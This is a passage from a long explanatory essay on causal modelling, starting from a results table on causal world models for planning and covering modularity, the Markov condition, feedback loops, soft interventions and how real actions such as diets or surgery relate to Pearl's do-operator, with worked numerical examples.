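| Causal, over the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
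| The same, given the true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, over learned hidden variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model over the observed variables found the exact graph in all 15 runs with 10 variables. Its advantage on familiar actions in those runs (0.25 against 0.31) is within the noise, but on new pairs of actions it was safer than each alternative in at least 13 of 15 paired comparisons. The results for 20 variables are in the same direction, but they come from only two graphs. The planner for the unstructured models in the table was given the variables that each action sets and overwrote their values in the simulation, which removed a large part of those models' original deficit.

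With only 500 training steps, the causal model had not yet removed any arrows from its graph, but it still did much better than the others on pairs of actions. Its advantage there came from having a separate mechanism for each variable and from treating actions correctly, so the learned graph does not explain the whole advantage. The environments also suited the model unusually well because their mechanisms were of the same general kind as its own. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the original model had learned a graph with no arrows and that the test had mostly measured whether models could extrapolate to extreme action values.

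The last row of the table shows what happens when the model's variables are wrong. This version of the causal model learned its own hidden variables and treated an action on the third observed variable, for example, as an intervention on the third hidden one, although nothing in training made the two correspond. It did worse than every model without causal structure. When the planner instead overwrote the observed variable directly, excess violations in the 10-variable environments fell from 0.68 to 0.34.

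## Changing one mechanism while the others stay fixed

The smoking calculations took the cancer rates of carriers and non-carriers from people whom nobody had interfered with, and applied them to people whom somebody forces to smoke. Modularity is the assumption that permits this. Formally, after an intervention on X, every other variable keeps its old probabilities given its parents:

$$P(v_i \mid pa_i,\, do(x)) = P(v_i \mid pa_i) \quad \text{for every } V_i \neq X$$

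The truncated factorisation also relies on the causal Markov condition, under which each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of every variable that is not its effect. This condition concerns independences within one distribution, whereas modularity concerns how the distribution before an intervention relates to the one after it. The two are easy to confuse because a structural causal model with no loops and with independent background variables satisfies both.

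### Where a calculation uses each assumption

Suppose a chemical plant runs a certain process on some days. When the process runs, it yields a saleable chemical with probability 0.8 and a pollutant with probability 0.8. The graph has an arrow from the process to each product and no arrow between the products. We want the probability of getting both products if the manager switches the process on. Probability theory alone gives

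$$P(\text{chemical, pollutant} \mid do(\text{on})) = P(\text{chemical} \mid do(\text{on}))\; P(\text{pollutant} \mid \text{chemical},\, do(\text{on}))$$

The Markov condition lets us drop "chemical" from the last factor, because the process is the pollutant's only direct cause and the chemical is not one of the pollutant's effects. Modularity then lets us replace do(on) with "on" in both factors, so we can take their values from records of ordinary days. The answer is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

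Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If the pollutant is a by-product of the reaction that makes the chemical, the plant gets both or neither, so the Markov condition fails. Modularity still holds, because each product has probability 0.8 however the process was started, and the correct probability of getting both is 0.80. If instead the products are independent given the process, but the manager can start it only by bypassing a filter, the pollutant's probability rises to 0.95. The Markov condition then holds before and after the intervention, but modularity fails, and the correct probability of getting both is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

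The both-or-neither plant is a version of an example by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. The natural response is that the graph lacks a variable for whether the reaction took place, and that adding it would explain the correlation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright thinks the Markov condition need not hold in a genuinely indeterministic system, where there may be no such variable to add.

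The encyclopedia also lists more ordinary failures of the Markov condition. If A, B and C are independent, then A + B and B + C are correlated because both include B, although neither causes the other. Two effects of a common cause can also stay correlated after conditioning on that cause if it is recorded only as "high" or "low". But giving up the condition altogether would undermine randomised trials, which depend on a special case of it. Random assignment removes the usual causes of treatment, and the Markov condition then implies that treatment and recovery are independent unless the treatment affects recovery.

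### Whether causes must be separately changeable

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward hold that modularity is part of what makes equations causal. On their view, each equation stands for a distinct mechanism, and mechanisms are distinct only if it is possible to interfere with one and leave the others alone, whether or not anyone has the tools to do so. This view is motivated by a link between causation and control. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they go further and argue that the Markov condition is "implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects".

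Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies that many causal systems are not modular, and distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, a system is modular if a second system is possible in which a single causal law is different and all the rest are the same. In the second, a system is modular if, as it stands, each effect has its own cause, which can move it through its whole range of values without changing any other effect. Cartwright argues against modularity in the second sense.

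Its main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a trip plate, which completes a circuit. A solenoid then attracts a catch, which releases a lever. The lever's movement pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the circuit. No cause can affect only the rack, because the rack is bolted to the lever and has to move with it.

Hausman's defence, as Cartwright presents it, is that the causes we usually name are incomplete. The rack and the circuit share the lever as a cause, but they don't share every helping factor and every possible disturbance. The bolts, for example, matter to the rack but not to the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of the reason the toaster has the causal laws it has, rather than a cause operating inside it. Even if we count them as a cause, they don't vary in the right way. The bolts always hold in toasters that meet the design. Some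 bolts are loose across a factory's whole output, but nothing guarantees that loose bolts are independent of other faults. Disturbances tend to break the link between lever and rack, whereas Hausman needs something that works with the lever to put the rack in any position we like.

I think the toaster refutes the claim that every effect has a cause it shares with no other effect. It is much weaker evidence against the claim the do-operator needs, which is that one mechanism can be replaced while the others stay fixed. If we take out the bolts and clamp the rack shut, the lever still moves when the catch releases it, and still breaks the circuit. This intervention is do(rack = shut), and it leaves the circuit's mechanism intact. Replacing a mechanism always produces a different system, which the operator is meant to describe, so the example holds even if a toaster without its bolts is no longer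 a toaster of that design.

The carburettor in Cartwright's 2007 book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* is a harder case for modularity. The geometry of its chamber fixes coefficients in several equations at once, so redesigning the chamber to change one of these laws changes the others too. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that an intervention can overrule an equation without altering its coefficients. Two falling objects have accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g, and nobody can change g for only one of them. But catching the first object adds a force that cancels gravity, so a₁ = 0 while a₂ is still g. Similarly, a flow regulator on one of the carburettor's tubes would fix the flow of gas there without changing the chamber.

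This reply works for hard interventions, which make the old coefficients irrelevant. It doesn't help us predict what would happen if the chamber supplied slightly more gas at every level of airflow. That question is about a coefficient, so the shared geometry matters as much as Cartwright says.

Cartwright also imagines a device whose parts work only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one link in the chain without disturbing them all. If causation requires modularity, then either nobody could build such a device or its parts don't cause one another to move, and neither seems right. Pearl answers that surgery is an operation on symbols and doesn't depend on what an experimenter can physically do. The equations for the sealed device still give do(X = x) a value, but no experiment on the device could check it, so confidence in that value has to come from similar mechanisms that people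 have taken apart.

Learning about causes doesn't always require a way to change them one at a time, either. Cartwright's example is the placebo effect. Taking a pill puts a drug in the blood, but it may also help patients by making them optimistic. Suppose the pill raises the drug level by 2 units and a recovery score by 10 points, and a dummy pill raises the score by 4. If the two effects simply add up, subtracting the dummy pill's effect leaves 6 points for the drug, or 3 per unit, even though no patient in the trial got the drug without the optimism.

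### The attempt to derive one assumption from the other

If Hausman and Woodward can derive the Markov condition from modularity, causal modellers have one fewer assumption to defend. They argue, roughly, that once a variable's direct causes are fixed, its remaining variation comes from influences peculiar to it, which act like small interventions on it. If a second variable varies with these influences, then the first can be used to manipulate the second, and so is a cause of it. Two variables that remain correlated given the direct causes of one must therefore be cause and effect.

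The both-or-neither plant would be a counterexample, since the chemical and the pollutant stay correlated given the process, although pouring away the chemical does not affect the pollutant. Hausman and Woodward argue in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004) that such cases violate a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), a direct reply to Cartwright, they concede gaps in their original argument, reconstruct it, and question how often the Markov condition fails.

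Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that the reconstructed proof is invalid, and that its premise is that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, not the advertised claim that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Daniel Steel, in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), also finds the argument invalid, and its conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition. Part of the trouble is that the argument states modularity in terms of independence between pairs of variables, which doesn't guarantee that the variables are all independent together. For example, two fair coin flips and a record of whether they match are independent in pairs, yet any two of them determine the third. Steel thinks a reformulation can make the argument valid, but doubts that it would then offer much new insight. Someone who uses the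 truncated factorisation should therefore defend modularity and the Markov condition separately.

### Loops

The equations of a model without loops have exactly one solution for each setting of the background variables. Surgery can't create a loop, so the same is true after any hard intervention.

But influence often runs both ways. Let X and Y be the temperatures of two adjoining rooms, and let U and V stand for each room's own heating:

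$$X = aY + U, \qquad Y = bX + V$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − ab)X = U + aV. If ab is not 1, there is a single solution:

$$X = \frac{U + aV}{1 - ab}, \qquad Y = \frac{V + bU}{1 - ab}$$

If ab = 1, the equations have no solution unless U + aV = 0, in which case they have infinitely many. The intervention do(X = x) removes the first equation and leaves Y = bx + V, which has one solution for any a and b. With a = b = 0.5 and U = V = 9, both rooms are at 18 degrees. Holding the first room at 10 degrees brings the second to 0.5 × 10 + 9 = 14 degrees.

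Observing X and setting X give different results here even without a hidden common cause. If U and V vary independently with equal variance, then across many days Y is on average 0.8 degrees higher for each extra degree in X, but setting X one degree higher raises Y by only 0.5. The observed figure is larger because warmth in the second room also warms the first. The truncated factorisation cannot correct for this, because it requires a product of factors equal to the joint distribution, and P(x | y) × P(y | x) is not in general the joint distribution of X and Y.

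Equations that form a loop may have several solutions or none. Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1. If X copies Y and Y copies X, the equations allow both to be 0 or both to be 1. If X copies Y and Y is the opposite of X, no values satisfy the equations. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré, Peters and Mooij, 2021) studies such models in general. A model with no solution has no distribution. A model with several solutions is compatible with many distributions, depending on how often each solution occurs, so P(y | do(x)) may have no single value. An intervention can also make a model with exactly one solution lose that property.

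Bongers and colleagues therefore define a class of "simple" models, in which the equations for any group of variables have exactly one solution once the values of all the other variables are given. The two rooms form a simple model whenever ab is not 1, and every model without loops is simple. Any hard intervention on a simple model gives another simple model, so every such intervention has a definite result. The test for independence must change, though. In general, conditioning on a variable inside a loop does not stop information from passing through it to other variables in the same loop, so d-separated variables can still be dependent.

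### Systems that settle down

Equations with a loop usually describe the resting state of a process that takes time. If each room responds to the other's temperature an hour earlier, the temperatures settle only when ab lies between −1 and 1. With a = 2 and b = 1, the equations have a unique solution, but any departure from it doubles every two hours, so the rooms will not stay there. After do(X = x), the second room reaches bx + V within an hour and stays there, so an intervention can make a system settle when it otherwise would not.

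An intervention can also take a solution away. Water flows into a bathtub at 12 litres a minute and drains at 0.2 litres a minute for each litre in the tub, so the level settles at 60 litres, where the outflow is also 12 litres a minute. If a pump takes over the drain and removes 10 litres a minute regardless of the level, the tub gains 2 litres a minute until it overflows, and the resting-state equations have no solution. If the pump removes exactly 12 litres a minute, every level is a solution, and the water stays at the level it had when the pump started. The model isn't simple, because the inflow and outflow together don't determine the level.

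The bathtub also shows why one should intervene on the process first and then look for the resting state. Outflow equals inflow in every settled bathtub, but only because the level was free to adjust. If a person with a bucket holds the level at 50 litres, the outflow is 10 litres a minute while the inflow is still 12. Someone who had seen only settled bathtubs might mistake the equality for the mechanism of the outflow. In this example, modularity holds for the minute-by-minute mechanisms but not for an equation that describes their eventual balance.

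*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives a method for translating vector autoregressive models, which predict each variable from a weighted sum of earlier values, into structural causal models of their equilibria. If the process is stable, the translation preserves the meaning of interventions. Even then, the equilibrium model leaves out how long the effects take. Raising the bathtub's inflow to 15 litres a minute eventually brings the level to 75 litres, but after one minute it has reached only about 63.

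### Soft interventions

Few policies fix a variable's value outright. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism P(x | pa_X) with a new one, P*(x | pa_X), in which X may still depend on its causes. Modularity then gives

$$P^*(v) = P^*(x \mid pa_X) \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

Take the version of the smoking example in which smoking raises the cancer rate from 0.20 to 0.30 among carriers and from 0.05 to 0.10 among non-carriers. A campaign halves everybody's probability of smoking, from 0.8 to 0.4 for carriers and from 0.2 to 0.1 for non-carriers. The overall cancer rate falls from 0.17 to

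$$0.5\,(0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.20) + 0.5\,(0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.1475$$

This figure can't be calculated from P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.20 and P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.125 alone. A quarter of the population still smokes, and four fifths of those smokers are carriers, for whom smoking is more dangerous. Averaging the two probabilities with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 gives about 0.144, which would be right if the remaining smokers were a random quarter of the population. To predict the result of a soft intervention, one generally needs the effect of X separately for each setting of the causes that X still responds to.

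Several conclusions carry over from hard interventions. The share of carriers stays at one half, because smoking does not affect the gene. The cancer rates within each combination of gene and smoking also stay the same, so a researcher could compute P(cancer | do(smoke)) from data collected during the campaign and would still get 0.20. More generally, if X has no influence on Y, changing only the mechanism of X cannot alter the distribution of Y.

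A soft intervention doesn't provide the independence that comes from cutting arrows. Smoking still depends on the gene, so comparing smokers with non-smokers is as misleading as before. The cancer rate among non-smokers rises from 0.08 to 0.11 because a larger share of them now carry the gene. A soft intervention also leaves loops in place. In the two rooms, changing a from 0.5 to 2 makes ab equal to 1, so the equations have no solution except by coincidence. Setting do(X = x) would have removed the loop.

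### Interventions on several variables

The effect of a hard intervention on several variables isn't always the sum of the separate effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. Stopping only one of them doesn't save the window, but stopping both does. In a variant, Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. Stopping Suzy still doesn't save the window, because Billy then throws. To see the difference that Suzy's rock makes, one has to keep Billy from throwing as well.

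Real policies often disturb mechanisms that nobody meant to touch. Cartwright makes this point in her 2007 book as an objection to the principle Pearl calls composition, under which forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Composition is a theorem about structural causal models, but a government that ensures an outcome that would have happened anyway may change much else in the process, as the plant manager did by bypassing the filter.

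Pearl responds that the surgical intervention is a building block for analysing messier ones. In his example, no law can stop people smoking, but a law can restrict cigarette advertising, and the effect of smoking on cancer is still relevant to what that law would achieve. This is right, provided the effects are combined correctly. If the restrictions worked like the campaign above, multiplying average effects would give 0.144, but the correct figure is 0.1475, which requires treating carriers and non-carriers separately.

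When a policy changes several mechanisms and we know the new ones, we can extend the formula for soft interventions by replacing the factor for each changed mechanism and keeping the others. The manager's answer of 0.76 comes from doing this for the pollutant. If we know only which variables' mechanisms changed, the other mechanisms still hold, and variables that are not downstream of any changed mechanism keep their old distribution. If we don't even know which mechanisms the policy changes, the graph and the old data no longer determine what will happen.

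## Which real actions count as do(X = x)

A person can lower their body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) by dieting or having stomach surgery. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) also mentions having a limb removed. Each of these could bring a person to a BMI of 25, but we wouldn't expect them all to have the same effect on life expectancy. In a causal graph with an arrow from BMI to mortality, however, do(BMI = 25) has a single effect on mortality, because the operator replaces the mechanism that determines BMI and leaves all the others unchanged. Diets, operations and amputations change other things too, so it isn't clear which of them, if any, do(BMI = 25) describes.

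### Variables made of other variables

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, trace one form of the problem to variables that are functions of other variables. Their example is total cholesterol, which consists of LDL and HDL cholesterol. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if only one is high.

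| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

A drug that brings everyone's total cholesterol to medium could reduce the risk in the whole population from about 0.48 to 0.1 or increase it to 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol it leaves high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would give a precise figure for whichever drug the researchers used, but its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the risk. Spirtes and Scheines think an honest answer would be the whole range, an average weighted by one's beliefs about how total cholesterol would be brought to medium, or "can't tell".

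Ignoring the ambiguity can also lead to the false conclusion that an action has no effect. In the example, high HDL raises the risk of another disease from 0.2 to 0.9. The graph has no arrow from total cholesterol to this disease, so a standard algorithm predicts that changing the total would not affect it. But nobody can change the total without changing HDL or LDL.

Setting a composite variable has an unambiguous effect on an outcome if the components affect that outcome only through the composite. Suppose that the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whatever the mixture of HDL and LDL. Setting the total to medium then gives a risk of 0.3, however it is done. Spirtes and Scheines call this effect determinate, though the effect on the HDL disease still depends on how the total is set. Observational data can provide evidence that an effect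 is determinate. In this example, once we know someone's total cholesterol, other diseases that reflect their HDL or LDL no longer help to predict heart disease. Given suitable assumptions about which independences could be coincidences, an algorithm can infer from this pattern that setting the total to a given level would produce the risk observed at that level.

### The demand for a specified intervention

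The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that the question behind studies of obesity and mortality is not clear enough. Records don't show how each person came to have a BMI of 20, and different ways of reaching it could lead to different outcomes for the same person. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes their conclusion that a person's outcome under an assigned BMI of 20 is "too vague a concept". Hernán gives "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" as an example of a causal question that people take for granted but that isn't a good scientific one. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* states the general rule that a variable is suitable for investigating an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it.

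This rule would exclude a lot of established epidemiology. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that high cholesterol, high blood pressure and the BRCA gene variants could no longer count as causes, and that epidemiologists could study only interventions.

It is also not obvious how specific an intervention must be. Johnston and colleagues note that a new diet leads people down different supermarket aisles and fills their kitchens with different smells. Nobody rules out these effects one by one before concluding that an overweight person who loses weight on a high-protein diet will also reduce their risk of heart disease. Drawing that conclusion requires a reason to think that the unspecified differences do not matter.

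### Pearl's ideal intervention

Pearl argues that do(x) does not refer to any procedure. In a 2015 post on the UCLA blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he grants that practical interventions tend to have side effects, but denies that this makes the effect of obesity itself undefined. Another post there describes setting obesity to x as a "virtual intervention", in which nature sets the level and leaves everything else intact. In his 2019 paper on the interpretation of do(x), Pearl gives three uses for knowing the effect of an intervention that nobody can perform.

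The effect of do(x) is a limit on what real interventions could achieve through X. If X is cholesterol and Y is life expectancy, the effect is how much a diet or drug could raise life expectancy by controlling cholesterol perfectly. If the effect is small, there is little point in looking for better ways to control cholesterol. If a diet does better than the limit, much of its benefit must come from something other than cholesterol.

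It also constrains the effects of the interventions we already have. Suppose that a diet I affects Y only through X, and that the relationships between them are linear and have no unmeasured confounders. If one unit of I changes X by a, and one unit of X changes Y by b, then one unit of I changes Y by ab. For example, if a diet lowers cholesterol by 20 units, and each unit less adds 0.05 years of life, the diet adds one year. We can work out without a decades-long trial that a new diet that lowers cholesterol by 30 units should add a year and a half. If b is zero, neither diet will lengthen life, however much it lowers cholesterol.

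The relationships need not be linear. For any chain of this kind,

$$E(Y \mid do(I)) = \sum_x P(x \mid do(I))\, E(Y \mid do(x))$$

In the version of the cholesterol example where the effect on heart disease is determinate, a diet that left 30% of people with low total cholesterol, 50% with medium and 20% with high would result in a heart disease risk of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. In the ambiguous version, medium total cholesterol would have no single risk to put in the sum.

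Finally, do(x) can serve as an intermediate step in a calculation. The do-calculus derivation of the front-door formula uses do(tar) to find the effect of smoking, although nobody sets the level of tar in anyone's lungs. The resulting formula does not contain do(tar). Pearl compares this with using complex numbers to prove a fact about real numbers.

Researchers who cannot set X cannot test a claim about do(x) directly, but they can test the model behind it. If the graph for diet, cholesterol and lifespan has the same form as the one for smoking, tar and cancer, a trial that randomises diet can refute the front-door formula's prediction. If the prediction succeeds, that also supports the model's claim about cholesterol. Pearl likens this to the discovery of Neptune through the anomaly it caused in the orbit of Uranus.

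However, a trial of one diet cannot show that other diets and drugs also work only through cholesterol. Comparing several interventions would be more convincing. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a similar suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues. If treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms improve health by similar amounts, we may be able to attribute the improvement to the weight loss itself.

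Pearl's reply deals with the objection that nobody can set obesity directly, but ambiguity is a separate problem. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl accepts that BMI is only a coarse proxy and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. An ideal intervention on all of them would have a definite effect, but researchers with only BMI records would still be in the position of someone who knows total cholesterol and has never heard of HDL and LDL.

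### Instructions that leave a choice open

A doctor who tells patients to choose diet 1 or diet 2 has not specified an intervention either. The do-operator replaces the old mechanism with a value, and "diet 1 or diet 2" doesn't specify one. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), Pearl examines whether an idea from philosophy could solve this problem.

David Lewis's "imaging" works on possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Supposing that X = x rules out the worlds where X has another value. Conditioning spreads their probability over all the remaining worlds, whereas imaging moves each excluded world's probability only to the remaining worlds most similar to it. Pearl shows that imaging gives the same result as do(x), provided that the most similar worlds are those that agree with the excluded world on everything not downstream of X, and that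 they receive its probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

Unlike the do-operator, imaging gives an answer for "x₂ or x₃". Pearl works out that this answer describes a policy in which the agent observes its circumstances z, then picks x₂ or x₃ at random, with odds equal to the ratio of P(x₂ | z) to P(x₃ | z). Real people may not choose this way.

In Pearl's example, a visitor has eaten badly at restaurant 1 and wishes they had asked the taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers normally take 80% of visitors to restaurant 1 and 10% to each of the others. If that is all we know, imaging gives restaurants 2 and 3 equal chances. But suppose that a tenth of the drivers are paid by restaurant 3 and always go there, while the rest go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. The overall shares are the same. If the visitor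 rules out restaurant 1, the chance of ending up at restaurant 2 is 90%, because every driver who isn't paid by restaurant 3 will go there.

If the food is good with probability 0.9 at restaurant 2 and 0.4 at restaurant 3, the chance of a good meal is 0.65 on the first calculation and 0.85 on the second. Deciding between them requires knowing how drivers choose when they have fewer options. Without knowing this, Pearl's structural answer is an interval, here from 0.4 to 0.9.

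The interval is correct for the restaurants because the food doesn't depend on who is driving. It can be wrong when people choose according to what suits them. Suppose half of all patients lose weight only on diet 1 and the other half only on diet 2. Either diet would work for 50% of patients if the doctor imposed it on everyone, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0.5. But if patients know which diet suits them, "choose diet 1 or diet 2" will work for all.

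Setting a composite variable is a disjunctive action of the same kind. In the first cholesterol example, "make the total medium" means "make only HDL high or make only LDL high", so the risk of heart disease could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The observed risk among people with a medium total is 0.61, and imaging gives the same answer. This would be the right forecast for a drug that produced high LDL alone and high HDL alone in the population's ratio of 8 to 3, but there is no reason to expect a drug to do so.

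### Making the link an explicit assumption

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, starts from a person who has to act, such as someone with a headache deciding whether to take aspirin. For each option, that person needs a probability distribution for how long the headache will last. Records of other people's headaches are useful only if something connects them to these distributions.

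To state the connection, Dawid uses a regime variable F, much like the extra node that Pearl once added to causal graphs. Its values here are 1 for imposing the treatment, 0 for withholding it, and "idle". F has no probability distribution, because the decision-maker chooses its value (whether that choice itself has causes is a separate matter). With T for the treatment a person actually receives and Y for the outcome, the simplest link between the regimes is

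$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp F \mid T$$

This means that once we know which treatment someone received, the distribution of Y doesn't depend on whether they got it in the ordinary course of events or because somebody intervened. If this holds, the observed outcomes of people who took aspirin are a guide to what will happen if I take it.

To explain when this link holds, Dawid separates the treatment a person was going to receive from the one they get. Suppose that half of all headaches start in the evening. Evening headaches last 4 hours without aspirin and 3 hours with it, while morning headaches last 1 hour without and half an hour with. People take aspirin for 80% of evening headaches and 20% of morning ones. The average durations in hours are then:

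| What the person was going to do | Aspirin imposed | Aspirin withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Take aspirin | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Not take aspirin | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Everyone | 1.75 | 2.5 |

Someone deciding whether to take aspirin without knowing what kind of headache they have needs the bottom row, which shows that aspirin shortens the headache by 45 minutes. The records cover only people who chose for themselves whether to take it. Headaches lasted 2.5 hours for those who took aspirin and 1.6 hours for those who didn't, so aspirin appears to prolong headaches.

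Two assumptions would make the records a reliable guide. Dawid's distributional consistency requires that imposing aspirin on people who were going to take it anyway does not change their distribution of outcomes, and that withholding it from people who weren't going to take it doesn't either. This is why the 2.5 and the 1.6 in the table match the records. Ignorability requires that, for a given imposed treatment, what people were going to do does not help predict how they will fare. The table violates this assumption, since 2.5 differs from 1.0 and 3.4 from 1.6. The records cannot reveal the violation, because everyone in them did what they were going to do. Ignorability therefore needs an argument from outside the data, and Dawid's best example of such an argument is that somebody assigned the treatments at random. If the records include the time of day, ignorability only needs to hold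 separately among evening headaches and among morning headaches.

Dawid takes distributional consistency for granted, which is reasonable for aspirin, because the pill is the same whoever decides I should swallow it. For BMI, it is the more doubtful assumption. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describe distributional consistency as the sense in which an intervention is "ideal". Suppose a clinic operates on everyone and adjusts each operation so that the patient ends up with a BMI of 25. Some patients would have had a BMI of 25 anyway, and they now also bear the risks of surgery. This operation isn't do(BMI = 25), because bringing about what would have happened anyway can still change other things, which is the reason Cartwright gave against the principle of composition.

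A standard causal graph makes equally strong assumptions but doesn't show them. Dawid shows that Pearl's causal graphs, which look just like graphs that represent only observed independences, are equivalent to graphs with a regime variable for every variable. Once the regime variable is explicit, it is easy to extend its values to real options. For BMI, the values of the regime variable F could be "idle", "diet", "surgery" and "amputation". The disputed claim that it doesn't matter how people reach their weight would then be the statement that mortality is independent of F given BMI.

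Whether this claim is true may depend on the options available. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) defines causes relative to the available decisions. A set of variables causes Y if the decisions can change Y but cannot affect it further once the values of those variables are given, and if no smaller set meets this condition. On this definition, BMI might be the cause of longer life for somebody choosing between two diets, but not for somebody whose options include amputation.

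### When an option is an intervention

Johnston and colleagues look for general principles that would justify treating a real option as an intervention. Their main example is an author who wants to sell as many books as possible and is deciding whether to write romance or science fiction. The author has many sales records and a causal graph that an algorithm inferred from them. In the graph, a book's sales depend on its genre and on the average sales of the author's earlier books. Romances sell better for authors whose average matches this author's, so based on the graph, the author would choose do(genre = romance).

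But the author cannot perform do(genre = romance). The genre in the data is the bookseller's classification of a finished book, and the author can only decide now to try to write a romance. Perhaps the author has only written science fiction and would write a bad romance. Or the author could write a typical science fiction novel with just enough odd features for the bookseller's algorithm to classify it as a romance. This would also change the recorded genre, but nobody would expect the graph to predict the book's sales.

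Johnston and colleagues therefore begin with a decision model, which contains no interventions. It is a function from the available options to probability distributions over everything that might happen. As with Dawid's regime variable, the options have no probabilities. The model covers both the books in the records and the one the author is about to write, and it needs an assumption to connect them.

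The most direct assumption is that all the books, including the new one, follow the same rule. Johnston and colleagues call this "conditionally independent and identical responses". Let H be the unknown rule that gives the distribution of sales for each genre g and each average of past sales r. For every book i and every option α,

$$P_\alpha(S_i = s \mid G_i = g,\, R_i = r,\, H) = H(s \mid g, r)$$

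and once we know H and a book's own genre and average, the other books tell us nothing more about its sales.

If the author accepts this, every option that affects the genre works as an intervention on it, though perhaps an imperfect one. Suppose that, for authors with this average, romances sell 8,000 copies and science fiction 5,000. An attempt at a romance turns into science fiction with probability 0.1, and an attempt at science fiction turns into a romance with probability 0.05. Trying to write a romance then has expected sales of 0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 7,700 copies, and trying to write science fiction has expected sales of 0.05 × 8,000 + 0.95 × 5,000 = 5,150.

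The assumption is reasonable for systems built to be regular, such as a light switch, but it is usually too strong for book sales. Johnston and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a symmetry between the data points. Once there are enough records, the author must treat other people's books as just as informative as their own. Suppose the author has written 1,000 books, of which 500 were romances that sold 3,000 copies each on average and 500 were science fiction that sold 9,000. Their overall average is 6,000, and in the unlimited records, authors with this average sell 8,000 copies of a romance. Under the assumption, the author must also forecast 8,000 for their next romance and dismiss the low sales of the previous 500 as bad luck.

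The symmetry also requires each book's sales to depend only on its own genre and average. In an example from Johnston and colleagues, giving one person $100 makes them $100 richer, but giving everybody $100 causes inflation, so no fixed rule connects what a person receives with how much richer they become.

### Precedent

The weaker assumption, which Johnston and colleagues call precedent, is that other people have already taken every action the decision-maker might take, in the same circumstances, and that the records include the results. The records don't have to show who did what.

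Johnston and colleagues return to the example of BMI. The records show which kind of practitioner each person consulted (Z), the BMI they reached (X) and whether they died during a long follow-up (Y). The records do not show the hidden variable E, which is how the person lost weight and what else was going on in their life. Johnston and colleagues assume that, once E and X are given, mortality follows the same rule for the people in the records and for the decision-maker. This assumption is weak by itself, because E can include anything relevant. They also assume precedent, which means that any combination of E and X that could result from one of the decision-maker's options has a positive probability in the records.

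Suppose that E has only two values, diet and surgery, and that mortality among people with a BMI of 25 is m_D for dieters and m_S for surgical patients. If dieters make up a share p₁ of the dieticians' clients who reach a BMI of 25, and a share p₂ of the surgeons' patients who do, the difference in mortality between the two groups is

$$(p_1 - p_2)(m_D - m_S)$$

Suppose the records show no difference. Either the method doesn't affect mortality, or the two groups contain exactly the same mixture of methods. If we can rule out the second explanation, we can conclude that only BMI matters.

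The assumption of absolute continuity of conditionals rules out a coincidence in which two groups use dieting and surgery at different rates, yet have the same mix of methods among those who reach a given BMI. Suppose we know how mortality depends on method and BMI, how often each group uses each method, and that the two groups have equal mortality. The assumption is that our beliefs about how often each method leads to each BMI in each group are still spread smoothly over the possibilities, so that no exact relationship between these rates has a positive probability. For example, say that 90% of the dieticians' clients diet and the rest have surgery, which is three times as likely as dieting to bring them to a BMI of 25. Dieters then make up 75% of the clients who reach that BMI. If only 25% of the surgeons' patients diet, dieters can make up the same share of those who reach it only if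 dieting is exactly nine times as likely as surgery to bring these patients to a BMI of 25, and the assumption gives that a probability of zero.

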